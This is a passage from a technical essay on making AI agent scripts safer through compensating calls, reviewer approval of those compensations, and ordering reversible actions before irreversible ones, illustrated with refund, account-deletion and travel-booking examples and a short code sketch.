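A compensation can time out, just like the call it is meant to offset. It also needs its own permissions, as Zhu and colleagues point out. A credential that only lets the script search for and delete customers is safer than an administrator's, but the script can't use it to restore a record.

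Compensation is riskiest when it is unclear whether the original call took effect. Suppose a $50 refund to customer 4417 times out and the script charges the customer $50 in case the refund went through. If it didn't, the company has taken $50 from someone it owed money. Trofimov and Novikov argue that a program should find out what happened before it compensates. If the refund request has an idempotency key, the script can resend it until it gets a response, then reverse the refund.

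Another option is a call that reverses a particular refund only if it took place. This is safe if the refund was lost, but not if it is late, because the service finds nothing to reverse and the refund then arrives. To prevent that, the service has to remember the reversal and reject the late refund.

The papers also disagree about whether a compensation needs its own approval. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), approving an action also approves its compensation, while *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate approval. Automatic approval is faster, which matters when a customer's record is missing. But a reviewer who agreed to pay customers might not have agreed to charge them. If the compensations are written into the program, the reviewer can decide on them in advance, along with the actions they would undo.

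### Plans that need an answer midway

Delaying an effect breaks any plan that depends on the response to it. Suppose a script emails each customer to ask whether they want to keep their account, then deletes the accounts of those who say no. A system that holds the emails until the rest of the plan has finished will wait forever, because the plan can't finish without the replies.

Quotes and holds solve this for some purchases, but they don't help in a negotiation, where the only way to learn how the other side will respond is to make an offer. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the best protection there is to send the offer and compensate if necessary. The company could split the account-closing script into two programs. The first sends the question, and the second, which someone reviews after the replies arrive, closes the accounts.

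### Putting irreversible calls last

A plan is easier to review if it reads first, then makes changes it can undo, and leaves irreversible calls until the end. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent has €1,500 for a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, finds it has overspent, and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid €900 for a trip that isn't happening. If the agent had checked both prices first, it would have found the problem before buying anything.

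Putting irreversible calls last reduces the number of early stops that may leave a permanent effect. The earlier plan has 20 calls and stops at the first failure or timeout, so it can stop early in 40 ways. Suppose two of the calls are irreversible and the program can undo the others. If the irreversible calls come first, 39 of the 40 early stops may leave a permanent effect, all except a clear failure of the first call. If they come last, only three may do so, which is few enough for a reviewer to examine closely. These are a timeout at call 19 and a failure or timeout at call 20.

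The account-closing script could follow the same order:

```
const customers = await readApprovedList();
checkRefundTotal(customers);
for (const c of customers) await markClosing(c);
for (const c of customers) await refundOnce(c, c.balance);
for (const c of customers) await deleteIfUnchanged(c);
await releaseFarewellEmails();
```

If this version fails before the first refund, no money or email has gone out, and the company can remove the "closing" marks. In the original loop, the first customer loses their account and receives a farewell email before the script tries to refund the second customer.

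Dependencies between calls can limit their order. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, a deletion is easier to undo than a refund and would normally come first. But if deleting a customer also removes the card details needed for the refund, the refund has to come first. A plan with two irreversible calls to different companies has to make one before the other. If the second fails permanently, the effect of the first remains, and Trofimov and Novikov explain that no software outside the two services can prevent this unless both let the caller prepare a change and commit it later.

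Reading everything first also gives the data more time to change. At one request per second, marking 40,000 accounts would take about 11 hours, so the first refund would rely on a balance that old. Working in batches of 100 cuts the wait to under two minutes, but the first 100 farewell emails go out before the script has reached the other 39,900 customers.
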